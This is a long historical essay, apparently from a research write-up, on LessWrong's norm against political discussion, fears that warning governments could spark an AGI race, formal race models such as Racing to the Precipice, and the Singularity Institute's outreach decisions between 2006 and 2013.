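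The best numbers for this worry come from Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and defended the old slogan in the comments on *Politics is hard mode*. He had compared the median page views of his 2014 posts by topic. Posts about charity and statistics did worst, while posts about politics got over 3,000 views and those about race and gender got about 8,000. The angry political posts he labelled as things he would regret writing got about 16,000, roughly five times as many as his posts on rationality or transhumanism. He concluded that LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics" and that its work on foundational questions would not survive if members relaxed the taboo. His figures make it plausible that politics would have taken over, but they come from a different website and measure what people click on, so they don't show that political threads would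 drive anyone away.

The only reason for the norm connected with AI risk was a fear of guilt by association. In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, one member wanted to talk about AI safety there without seeming to endorse unrelated political content, and suspected that a bitter argument in 2009 had already linked AI safety with political drama. Another had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life, largely because outsiders could find so much there to hold against a person. Yudkowsky's 2012 rule against talk of violence was also partly meant to prevent guilt by association.

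This is a form of the fear of discredit, but it differs from the backfire argument. The people who held it thought that quarrels about feminism or elections would damage the case for AI safety. They did not say that campaigning about AI would damage it, so someone could agree with them and still want a public campaign for AI regulation, run from a website devoted to it. The clearest statements of the fear date from more than ten years after the essay, so they are weak evidence of what people thought in 2007.

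### Three imaginary posts from 2010

If a LessWrong member had proposed in 2010 that Congress license every project trying to build AGI, the post would not have gone against Yudkowsky's essay, because its topic would have been the law and it would have attacked no party. Some readers would probably have recited the slogan anyway, since American parties already fought over regulation in general. But even a defender of the taboo wrote in 2012 that members could, if they really needed to, discuss something like a pending bill in Congress to regulate Friendly AI research. The member would have had more trouble with readers who shared Yudkowsky's doubts and objected to the proposal itself, asking how an inspector could recognize a safe design.

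LessWrong members would have been less receptive to a post praising one party for an AI bill. Yudkowsky would have advised discussing the bill's clauses and leaving out the praise. Under the broader norm, members would not have wanted the post at all, and they would have had good reasons. Readers would have judged the bill by its sponsors, supporters of the other party would have felt unwelcome, and outsiders might have concluded that worrying about AI was a party cause. Because the post would have taken a party's side on AI itself, rather than on an unrelated issue, it might also have helped politicize AI, which people in the AI risk community had a separate reason to fear.

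The forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, later included this distinction in its written rules. *Politics on the EA Forum* keeps posts for or against a candidate off the front page, but posts about policies directly connected to the movement's main causes can appear there. AI risk is one of those causes, so a post on the merits of an AI bill would be eligible for the front page, unlike a post urging readers to vote for the bill's sponsor.

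The third member might have written about how legislatures regulate new technologies, using nuclear power and genetically modified crops as cases. Such a post would have been close to what Yudkowsky recommended, because the cases are mostly old and the point is general. Only the broadest version of the norm would have discouraged it. But anyone who later advised a government on AI would have needed this kind of knowledge, so if the norm kept members from writing such posts, it did real damage and went further than Yudkowsky had recommended.

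### Did the norm leave the community unprepared?

In March 2019 a member wrote that the slogan had itself been a mind-killer, at least for them. They had read the essay carelessly and concluded that political discussion was pointless, which made them less interested in politics for years. They had some influence over policy in their own field and thought they would otherwise have used it sooner. They blamed their own reading more than Yudkowsky. Several commenters were unmoved, and one said that talking about politics as a spectator isn't very important anyway.

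Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made the broader case in June 2021 in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling*. He counted 32 posts that cited Yudkowsky's essay and had at least 32 points each from readers' votes, which made it one of the most heavily quoted essays on the site. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had not told anyone to be apolitical. But he argued that people who read that politics makes everyone "go funny in the head", and who doubt that they are exceptions, may decide not to think about politics and then get worse at it from lack of practice. He added that over time the community may also attract people who dislike politics and lose people who are good at it. At least five people he respected had told him that they found it hard even to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

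Critch mainly worried that people were neglecting what happens when many AI systems serve many people and organizations with conflicting aims. He had found it harder to interest LessWrong readers in this than to interest other AI researchers who had moral concerns about their work. Other members had already pointed out that it was odd to plan for a machine that would transform the world and expect never to reach a political question. A Friendly AI that acted on humanity's values would need a method for weighing different people's values against each other, and designing that method is much like designing a voting system.

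The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Critch was conflating two activities: studying how conflicts work and how they might stop people from getting what they all want, and trying to shift the balance of power. Christiano thought the AI safety community did a lot of the first and avoided the second. He deliberately avoided the second himself, preferring work from which everyone could gain. He guessed that less than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with situations involving several AIs, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of the work in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and he asked Critch for better estimates. He also thought these communities were far more interested in AI governance than other AI researchers were.

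Critch accepted the comparison but thought it was the wrong one to make, because the average AI researcher does not decide what governments and companies do with AI. The people who do are highly skilled at gaining and using power, and he thought LessWrong readers mostly looked down on those skills. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo similarly complains that rationalists and effective altruists are averse to thinking about how incentives and power skew their own judgement, though he is writing about his decision to accept a job offer, not about policy.

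Bensinger and Alexander had already disagreed about whether this kind of skill matters. Bensinger warned in 2014 that a community with a slogan against politics would put off people with the connections and expertise to handle a public controversy. Alexander doubted that people who argue a lot about abortion are better at handling one, and said he would rather recruit business managers, sports captains or people who had worked at nonprofits. He was probably right about abortion debaters, but a community that wants to influence legislation also needs people who know how a committee works, and those people tend to like politics.

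A milder reply is that members could learn about politics elsewhere. In the 2019 discussion, one member proposed keeping political talk offline, and another suggested working for a party or a member of parliament for a few months. Either would have taught them more than a comment thread, but these options favour people who live near like-minded friends or can spare the time. A commenter on the 2020 notice already regretted not having learned more about politics earlier.

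The norm should not be given too much of the blame. Yudkowsky had set out his case against AI regulation in 2001, six years before the essay, so the essay cannot have been its source. People close to the Singularity Institute also kept analysing regulation while the norm was strong, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of possible responses to AGI covered it at length. The site's moderators could also suspend the norm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they put Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly updates on the front page, although the posts were openly political and one called for the end of the World Health Organization. In the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, the moderators admitted that this broke their guidelines and said that members needed the information. They could have made a similar exception for AI law if they had thought it urgent.

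Critch's point about who joins and who leaves is harder to answer. If the norm put off people with a talent for politics, they would not have been on LessWrong to complain about it, and nobody seems to have looked for them. The norm has since weakened. The site's administrators stopped discouraging posts about American politics, though they still keep most of them off the front page, and in December 2025 a member proposed a political coalition.

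Critch also described people keeping quiet for a reason that had little to do with the essay. For a time, he wrote, influential people in the community, and sometimes he himself, deliberately avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve. They feared that asking would set states and companies against each other, perhaps to the point of war. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, remembered having to defend a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?", a question much like the one Hibbard had raised in 2003. Both men were recalling events from years earlier, but they were describing their own conduct, and they said their motive was fear of starting a contest for AI. By 2021 Critch thought there was no longer any point in keeping quiet, since the American and Chinese governments had already declared AI important.

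## The fear of alerting governments, and a model of an AI race

Critch and Yudkowsky's accounts of avoiding questions that might start a contest for AI came years later, but between 2009 and 2014 a few writers discussed a related worry in print. They thought AGI might let one country dominate all the others, and that governments had not yet noticed. Some asked whether it was wise to point this out.

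### An "AI Manhattan Project"

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, asked whether states could agree to develop AI slowly. He was worried about an "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement by AI that Yudkowsky expected. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down, while others objected that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

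In an abstract for a book about the singularity, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from a race to build drones. A country that is slightly behind in drones can still deter its rivals with older weapons. But a country that reached an intelligence explosion a few months early might be many generations of technology ahead by the time its rivals reached one, and might then be able to disarm even nuclear powers safely. A state might therefore launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to the technology. Leads of that length seemed realistic, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

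An accident with AI could kill everyone, while the winner of a race to build it would keep most of the benefits, so each state would be tempted to trade safety for speed. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless powers to take the lead. They thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, partly because a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

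Shulman and Armstrong did not ask whether publishing this was dangerous, though a defence official could have read the abstract as an argument for getting AGI first.

### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, Bostrom (2011) called this worry an attention hazard. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. For example, an enemy has countless methods to choose from, and defenders who keep talking about viruses suggest that viruses are a better choice than explosives. An archived draft of the paper contained this definition by December 2009.

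The concept answers the obvious objection that anyone could already read about superintelligent machines or see them in films. A general may have seen all those films without ever considering whether to fund AGI.

Bostrom did not use AI as his example, though, and he did not recommend silence. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will conclude that the idea is valuable. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. He also wrote that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay private, and the same scepticism is fair towards any small group that decides what the public should hear.

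The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a well-informed government would always race. Bostrom argued that a country far ahead of its rivals may do better to slow down, because its inventions leak. If it already has the best conventional weapons, rushing to build an atomic bomb mainly brings forward the day when its enemies have one too. This argument would not persuade a government to slow down if it thought a rival was close behind, or that the first AGI would decide the race for good.

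### Tomasik asks before posting

Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with reducing suffering, applied the worry to AI. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), he predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate any advanced AI project from a company like Google, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He thought a race between the United States and China was a reasonable possibility and suggested that donors consider supporting international cooperation. But a friend had told him that it might be better if the idea of an AI arms race did not become too widely known, because governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for work on Friendly AI.

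Tomasik supported the friend's point with a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. This is a rare record of a military audience hearing the warning, and they reasoned much as the friend feared. But the discussion was informal, and the participants did not set policy. They were also explaining why their country wouldn't stop, not proposing that it start a programme.

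Tomasik himself felt that talking about arms races was "not too risky". He argued that the basic idea was already in popular films, and that governments could not work out how to verify a treaty without knowing what technology it covered. If they heard about the problem decades early, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. He had also never heard anyone else criticize people for discussing arms races in public, though he noticed that people who think the subject is too dangerous to discuss will not say so in public. The same bias affects the written record of this fear, since those who felt it most strongly probably wrote the least.

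Tomasik first published the piece on LessWrong, as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. The post treated public discussion of the idea as an open question, and a commenter asked whether he had just posted it in public anyway. Someone else replied that a LessWrong post was hardly a concerted effort to reach government circles. Tomasik explained that he had first discussed whether to post in two private conversations, and that the consensus was in favour. He wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried to make the idea widely known to governments.

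This is direct evidence that the fear of alerting governments affected what Tomasik did, but the effect was small. He consulted two people and then published. He had no campaign to call off, and he leaned toward thinking that governments should understand the danger.

Others in the thread were more worried, either that governments would believe warnings about AI or that nobody would. One commenter thought governments might overlook AGI until it was too late, and added that if this seemed to be happening, "we should probably encourage it". Another wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." James Miller posted scenarios from his book, including the nuclear first strike. A reader objected that such fantasies were bad publicity when it was already hard to get people to take AI risk seriously.

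In 2017 a LessWrong member combined the two fears. The member argued that the public associated AGI with the *Terminator* films and saw it as laughable and nerdy, which might be holding off an arms race. If AGI came to look like a serious prize that would let the winner take over the world, the race would start sooner. On this view, safety advocates should want the subject to stay out of the mainstream.

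The member was not sure the argument was right, because wider interest would also bring talent and government money into safety research. One critic called the argument incredibly weak, pointing out that advocates were mostly trying to spread awareness of the risk, not of what AI could do. The critic also asked how anyone knew that informed leaders would race instead of cooperating. Another commenter doubted that LessWrong could change public opinion enough for the question to matter.

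### Governments in *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to an intelligence explosion. He thought a powerful state might also steal a foreign project, or destroy one it could not acquire. He wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was imminent (reproduced in Carrigan 2023, *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*). He expected them to look harder once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near.

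The book also lists reasons why officials might still miss the danger, including politicization, loss of credibility and industry lobbying. Even the Manhattan Project took extraordinary effort to start. The physicist Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project reached full size. This suggests that governments are less easily alerted than Tomasik's friend feared.

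Bostrom thought that private individuals would have the most influence while states remained mostly oblivious, or if individuals' early efforts changed when states joined in or the attitude with which they did so. He therefore suggested that activists focus on those situations. His argument could support either letting governments stay oblivious or speaking to them first to influence how they think about AGI, and he did not choose between the two.

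In a later chapter, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarizes, he described the same temptation to sacrifice safety in a race. He had already helped write a mathematical model of such a race.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

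A team gets 1 point if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions.

The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard AGI is to build. In this case, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

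Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. That costs it ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss are equal at the equilibrium, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, while five teams each choose *s* = 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent.

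The race also leaves both teams worse off. If both committed to complete safety, each would still win half the time, so each would expect 0.5 points. In the race, each expects only 0.25, because half of its victories end in disaster. Both would therefore gain from a treaty if each could trust the other to keep it.

### The "curse of too much information"

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. The weaker a team is, the more safety it has to give up to compete. The equilibrium level of safety for a team with capability *x* is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, and the overall risk is 67 per cent.

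In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, and its expected score is then also *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore choose *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. This means a leader takes more care when its advantage is large than when a rival is close behind.

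These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give for several races:

| μ | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Having no knowledge is never more dangerous here than having partial or full knowledge. But full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge, as when enmity is 0.5 and μ = 1. Some of the risks are zero because the model is stylized and assumes that a team can remove all risk by being careful enough.

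Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the overall risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues, citing Bostrom's paper, called their result about information an information hazard. The information in their model is only about how capable the teams are, and every team already knows that AI will be powerful and might cause a disaster. The result therefore applies to a laboratory that publishes its latest test scores, but it is not an argument against warning the public about AGI, because such a warning doesn't tell a laboratory how far ahead its rival is.

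### Alarm in the model

The model is more useful for examining other effects of alarm. If a warning brings a third team into the two-team race, with μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This is the simplest form of the strategic attraction fear. The third team could be a new government programme or a company founded out of concern about AI.

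The same warning might also reduce enmity, if people came to care more about avoiding disaster than about who wins. In this case the risk depends on *n* multiplied by *e*, so adding a third team would not change the risk if enmity fell from 1 to two-thirds. If enmity fell further, the world would be safer than before. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Governments probably couldn't do much of this without hearing about the problem.

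The published model leaves out teams that don't believe in the danger, but they can be added. A team that thinks disaster is impossible has no reason to spend anything on safety. If it faces one team that understands the risk, the careful team chooses *s* = 1/3 but usually loses, and the chance of disaster is about 93 per cent. Convincing the sceptic would reduce that to 50 per cent. But if both original teams already understand the danger, and a warning attracts a third team that believes only in AI's power, the risk rises from 50 to about 89 per cent. So a warning could greatly reduce or increase the risk, depending on who hears it and whether they believe that AI is dangerous or only that it is powerful.

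The paper also leaves out regulation. If a law forced both of the original teams to keep their safety at 0.8 or above, the risk would be 20 per cent. If the law covered only one team, the other would take some advantage of this, but the risk would still fall to about 27 per cent, because the uncovered team also fears disaster. But if the uncovered team ignored safety completely, the law would raise the risk from 93 to 98 per cent by making the careful team even less likely to win. The displacement fear is therefore sound in this model only if the teams the law doesn't cover are careless.

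None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*. The model also fixes the number of teams in advance, so it cannot predict whether a warning would bring in a new team, which is what Tomasik and his friend most needed to know.

### Luck and near-ties

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version of the model. A quantity called *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 73 per cent of the time when *m* is 5, and almost always when *m* is 50. The original model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

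Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state has less reason to cut corners if doing so hardly changes its chance of winning. With luck in the model, the race is still never riskier when states know nothing than when each knows only its own capability. But when leads are not very decisive, the race is now safer if states can see each other's capabilities than if each sees only its own. In the main example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which assumes high enmity, this holds until *m* reaches about 6. Above that, openness is more dangerous, because two states that can see they are nearly level will both sacrifice safety.

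The researchers use Cold War cases to illustrate the dangers of both secrecy and openness. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check this, thought they were far behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States hurried to catch up. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, so they don't test it.

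Another of their examples is closer to the backfire argument. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt warned of a possible German bomb and helped to start a crash programme. He later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But he was asking the president to act against a rival. A scientist who asked governments to slow down together would be sending a different message, though officials might still take it as a reason to act against a rival.

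Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk, because states cut more corners when they think a lead will be decisive. They gave media excitement about language models as an example, because experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. But the mechanism still matters for anyone who warns about AGI, because predicting that it will arrive soon and give the winner total power implies that a lead will be decisive.

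Other models suggest that races are not inevitable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind will hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is only moderate or the state isn't very capable. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a pact that both sides have reason to keep, in which the state that is behind gives up one technology in exchange for the leader sharing other discoveries. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly in a competitor's own interest. If that is right, a warning that convinced competitors of the danger could remove their reason to race.

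### Two governments or a dozen companies

Tomasik thought government involvement might be an improvement, since a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers. Two governments can negotiate, watch each other and punish cheating over many years, whereas a dozen companies might never manage to coordinate. In his revised paper he added that governments that recognized the problem might be able to impose moratoria on private development. A LessWrong commenter replied that governments have "some really scary terminal values".

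Bostrom also thought that if political elites took the risk seriously enough, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Carrigan called Bostrom's expectations politically naive, particularly his apparent assumption that technology companies were not already tied to the national security system. If companies do have such ties, an alarmed government might protect and subsidize them instead of restraining them, and the number of competitors would stay the same.

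*Racing to the Precipice* supports Tomasik only if enmity stays the same when governments replace companies. With μ = 1 and nobody knowing any capabilities, 12 developers that hate losing as much as disaster (an enmity of 1) face a 92 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 50 per cent for two equally hostile governments. But companies may mind losing much less. If their enmity is only 0.1, the risk from all 12 is about 17 per cent, and replacing them with two governments whose enmity is 1 would roughly triple it.

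## How far fear shaped the Singularity Institute's choices, 2006 to 2013

Carl Shulman, who helped write the model of an AI race, worked for the Singularity Institute. If fear of a backlash stopped anyone from campaigning about AI, the evidence should be easiest to find there. The staff thought AI might kill everyone, they had a growing audience, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a campaign would do harm. They never campaigned for a law. But they worked hard to attract attention from 2006 to 2012, and when they cut back on outreach in 2013, they gave reasons that had little to do with public alarm.

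### Summits, fellows and "evangelism"

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the Institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years, through the Singularity Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He was asking donors to fund a change of direction. His description fits the years after the first Summit in 2006, but not the early years, when the Institute meant to build an AI itself. The Institute even had a media director, Michael Anissimov, who publicly answered critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers.

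Early in 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute and took notes on what everyone was doing. None of the activities listed involved legislators or officials. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality. Shulman and Anna Salamon were trying to get the group's ideas published in any academic venue that would take them. Murray ran a programme that gave visiting fellows room and board for a few months, and some of them another $1,500 a month, while they worked on problems such as how to model friendliness. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects like nutrition. The staff also listed "evangelism", which meant interesting more people in their work and preparing to recruit a team that could build Friendly AI.

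The Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Its small budget is enough to explain why it had no lobbyists, but not why nobody there published even an open letter calling for a law, which would have cost almost nothing.

The Summits are hard to reconcile with a policy of secrecy. Every year the Institute gathered technologists, futurists and entrepreneurs to hear about AGI, and made a small profit. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor, told Karnofsky that he valued the Summit as a place to spread these ideas, according to GiveWell (2011). The Summit also helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. Anyone who mainly feared that talking about AGI would lead people to build it should have considered investors and AI developers the worst audience. The Summits are weaker evidence about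 the fear of a public panic, because most attendees already liked technology.

### Secrecy about methods

The staff kept some of their technical work private. They told Karnofsky that their mission was to ensure that Friendly AI came before unfriendly AI, and that publishing knowledge that would help anyone build AGI could work directly against that mission. Muehlhauser gave this as part of the reason Yudkowsky and his collaborators had published almost none of their technical research from 2005 to 2007.

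Karnofsky doubted this was the right decision. He thought a group with unusual insight into AGI should be able to produce something harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software, and gain money and prestige from it. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

Here fear of doing harm clearly changed what the Institute did, as its staff said at the time. But they feared that other developers would use their results, which could happen even if the public had never heard of AI risk. The secrecy is not evidence that they feared campaigning, because they could have campaigned for a law without publishing any of this work.

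### The 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's claims

In August 2010 a graduate student in mathematics published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on LessWrong. The student thought Yudkowsky was driving away the people who ought to be working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and Marcello Herreshoff, a collaborator, would have the task of recognizing another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Readers could easily take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than almost anyone else's, and they had no way to check it. They would suspect him of chasing status and think less of everything he supported, including efforts to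 prevent extinction. People who had never read him would then avoid the subject so that nobody would associate them with it.

The student concluded that speakers with too little credibility make extinction more likely, even if what they say is true. On this view, donating to the Institute probably did more harm than good. The student advised supporters to withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

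This is an unusual backfire argument because the harm comes from who is speaking and how. The student wanted many more people to think seriously about existential risk, and would presumably have welcomed a campaign led by people the audience trusted.

The Institute's leaders don't seem to have been very worried. According to the student, Shulman accepted that the Institute had done some damage but thought its overall effect was positive. The student thought Vassar believed that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful, but allowed that this might be a misunderstanding. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that he would rather have a few really good allies than many mediocre ones who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing.

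Other readers were divided. Some admired Yudkowsky's bluntness and thought audiences notice when a speaker is hiding an odd opinion. One newcomer thought the student had understated the problem. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by a member known as Roko, who left the site after the quarrel, and the newcomer argued that outsiders who read about this would reasonably suspect a cult. Another reader doubted that anyone at that month's Summit except regular LessWrong readers had heard of the affair.

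Someone also asked why ordinary people's opinions mattered if a small group of scientists was going to solve the problem. One reader answered that legislators, funding agencies, investors and, eventually, military leaders could matter quite a lot. Another expected to have little effect on Congress, which would have to perform far better than usual to make good policy about AI. This reader cited politicians who had denounced prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as "terror markets". That is a reason to think lobbying would be useless, but the reader did not say it would be dangerous.

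In October the student published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, regretting having paid too little attention to how the criticism would sound. In a note added to the original post in February 2014, the student wrote that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. Its concerns were legitimate, the student now believed, but less important than they had seemed, and they did not apply to the Institute as it was by then. This judgement came more than three years after the post, and nobody ever measured how many people Yudkowsky had put off or attracted.

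LessWrong's members still worried about looking like a cult. In a 2011 thread, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, one member imagined a famous critic attacking the Institute, and hoped that a good reputation would reduce future opposition from politicians. A contributor advised the Institute to engage with academics, because visitors to its website could not find a single peer-reviewed journal article after ten years. The contributor thought the Institute had moved faster by ignoring a mostly useless academic literature, but then had to keep answering basic questions, such as why nobody could simply tell an AI to maximize human happiness.

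### GiveWell's doubts about competence

The Institute had a more practical reason to care about its reputation, because donors cared about it. GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's dangers, but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted many of the Institute's most controversial premises but doubted that it had the right team. He saw no patents or commercial products, its publications were in philosophy, and the famous speakers at its Summits rarely endorsed its mission. The staff replied that they were already trying to publish in academic journals and form more prestigious connections.

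A year later, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky complained that the endorsements were still missing. Because one of the Institute's major goals was to raise awareness of AI risks, its failure to produce clear, concise and compelling arguments made him doubt its general competence. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that he thought the objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In July 2012 he published a longer response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, addressed mostly to a broad audience.

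The Institute also began to publish more. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reported more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all previous years combined, although some of these had slipped into 2013. The Institute's first priority for 2011 and 2012 had been research meant for the public, and its second had been outreach, education and fundraising.

Fear of being discredited therefore did influence the Institute in these years. The staff worried that academics and donors would think them incompetent, so they published more to explain themselves better. Karnofsky, the critic with the most influence over donors, wanted them to argue their case more effectively in public. But people talking to a potential funder tend to emphasize what he values, so the staff may have had worries that they didn't mention in these exchanges.

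### Outreach to governments as an open question

In 2012 Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, began a series on LessWrong called *AI Risk and Opportunity*, hoping to work out what people who feared AI should do. His list of unanswered questions included how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how to deal with governments and corporations, and which problems were too dangerous to discuss. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Summit had contributed another question, whether there was such a thing as bad publicity for the cause. Muehlhauser probably would not have asked these questions publicly if the Institute had already settled on a doctrine against campaigning.

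A respondent from FHI answered nearly all of them. This person thought that anything that made the field look like one for cranks was bad publicity, and that attempts to stop people from building dangerous AI were unlikely to succeed. But the respondent also wanted contact with policymakers, saw little benefit in restricting discussion of most problems, and would have preferred that the military develop AI rather than companies or academics. The respondent wrote that if governments ever became so concerned about AI that a laboratory's location mattered, that would mean "tremendous progress" in getting people to take the subject seriously. Tomasik's friend, who feared an early race, would have seen that level of government concern as a danger.

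The fullest explanation of the research-first strategy from these years is Muehlhauser's *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012). He divided the possible work into gathering money and supporters, working out a strategy, and acting directly. He listed regulation and bans as direct actions, each followed by "Or not?", and cited writers for and against regulation. He doubted that people who wanted a ban could overcome the economic and military incentives to keep developing AI, and he knew of no group pushing for either policy. He wrote that most researchers in the field concentrated on strategic research first because they were so unsure which actions would help.

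Some readers did argue that warnings could backfire. When one reader suggested promoting safety among AI researchers and investors, which seemed almost certain to do no harm, Muehlhauser added the idea to his list, but another reader disagreed. This reader argued that warning researchers meant telling them AGI would be both very powerful and dangerous, when they were probably inclined to think their own AGI would be powerful and safe. They might believe only that AGI would be powerful, and work harder on it. The reader thought that even if the warning corrected as many as half of the researchers, it might not be worthwhile if the rest only worked harder.

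A participant in the earlier discussion worried instead that AGI developers would learn that there were "safety issues", adopt inadequate guidelines and consider the problem solved. Either argument could apply equally to ministers and generals, but these readers were discussing outreach to AI researchers. The Institute continued that outreach.

The belief in a hard takeoff also affected how the staff thought about government. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that an AI might become superintelligent faster than policymakers could develop safety measures. A law passed only once an emergency had begun might therefore come too late, but that is little reason to avoid asking for one years in advance. To reject asking early as well, the staff also had to believe either that nobody would listen or that nobody yet knew what a useful law would require, and by 2012 they had stated both.

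### Past crises and the policymakers who handled them

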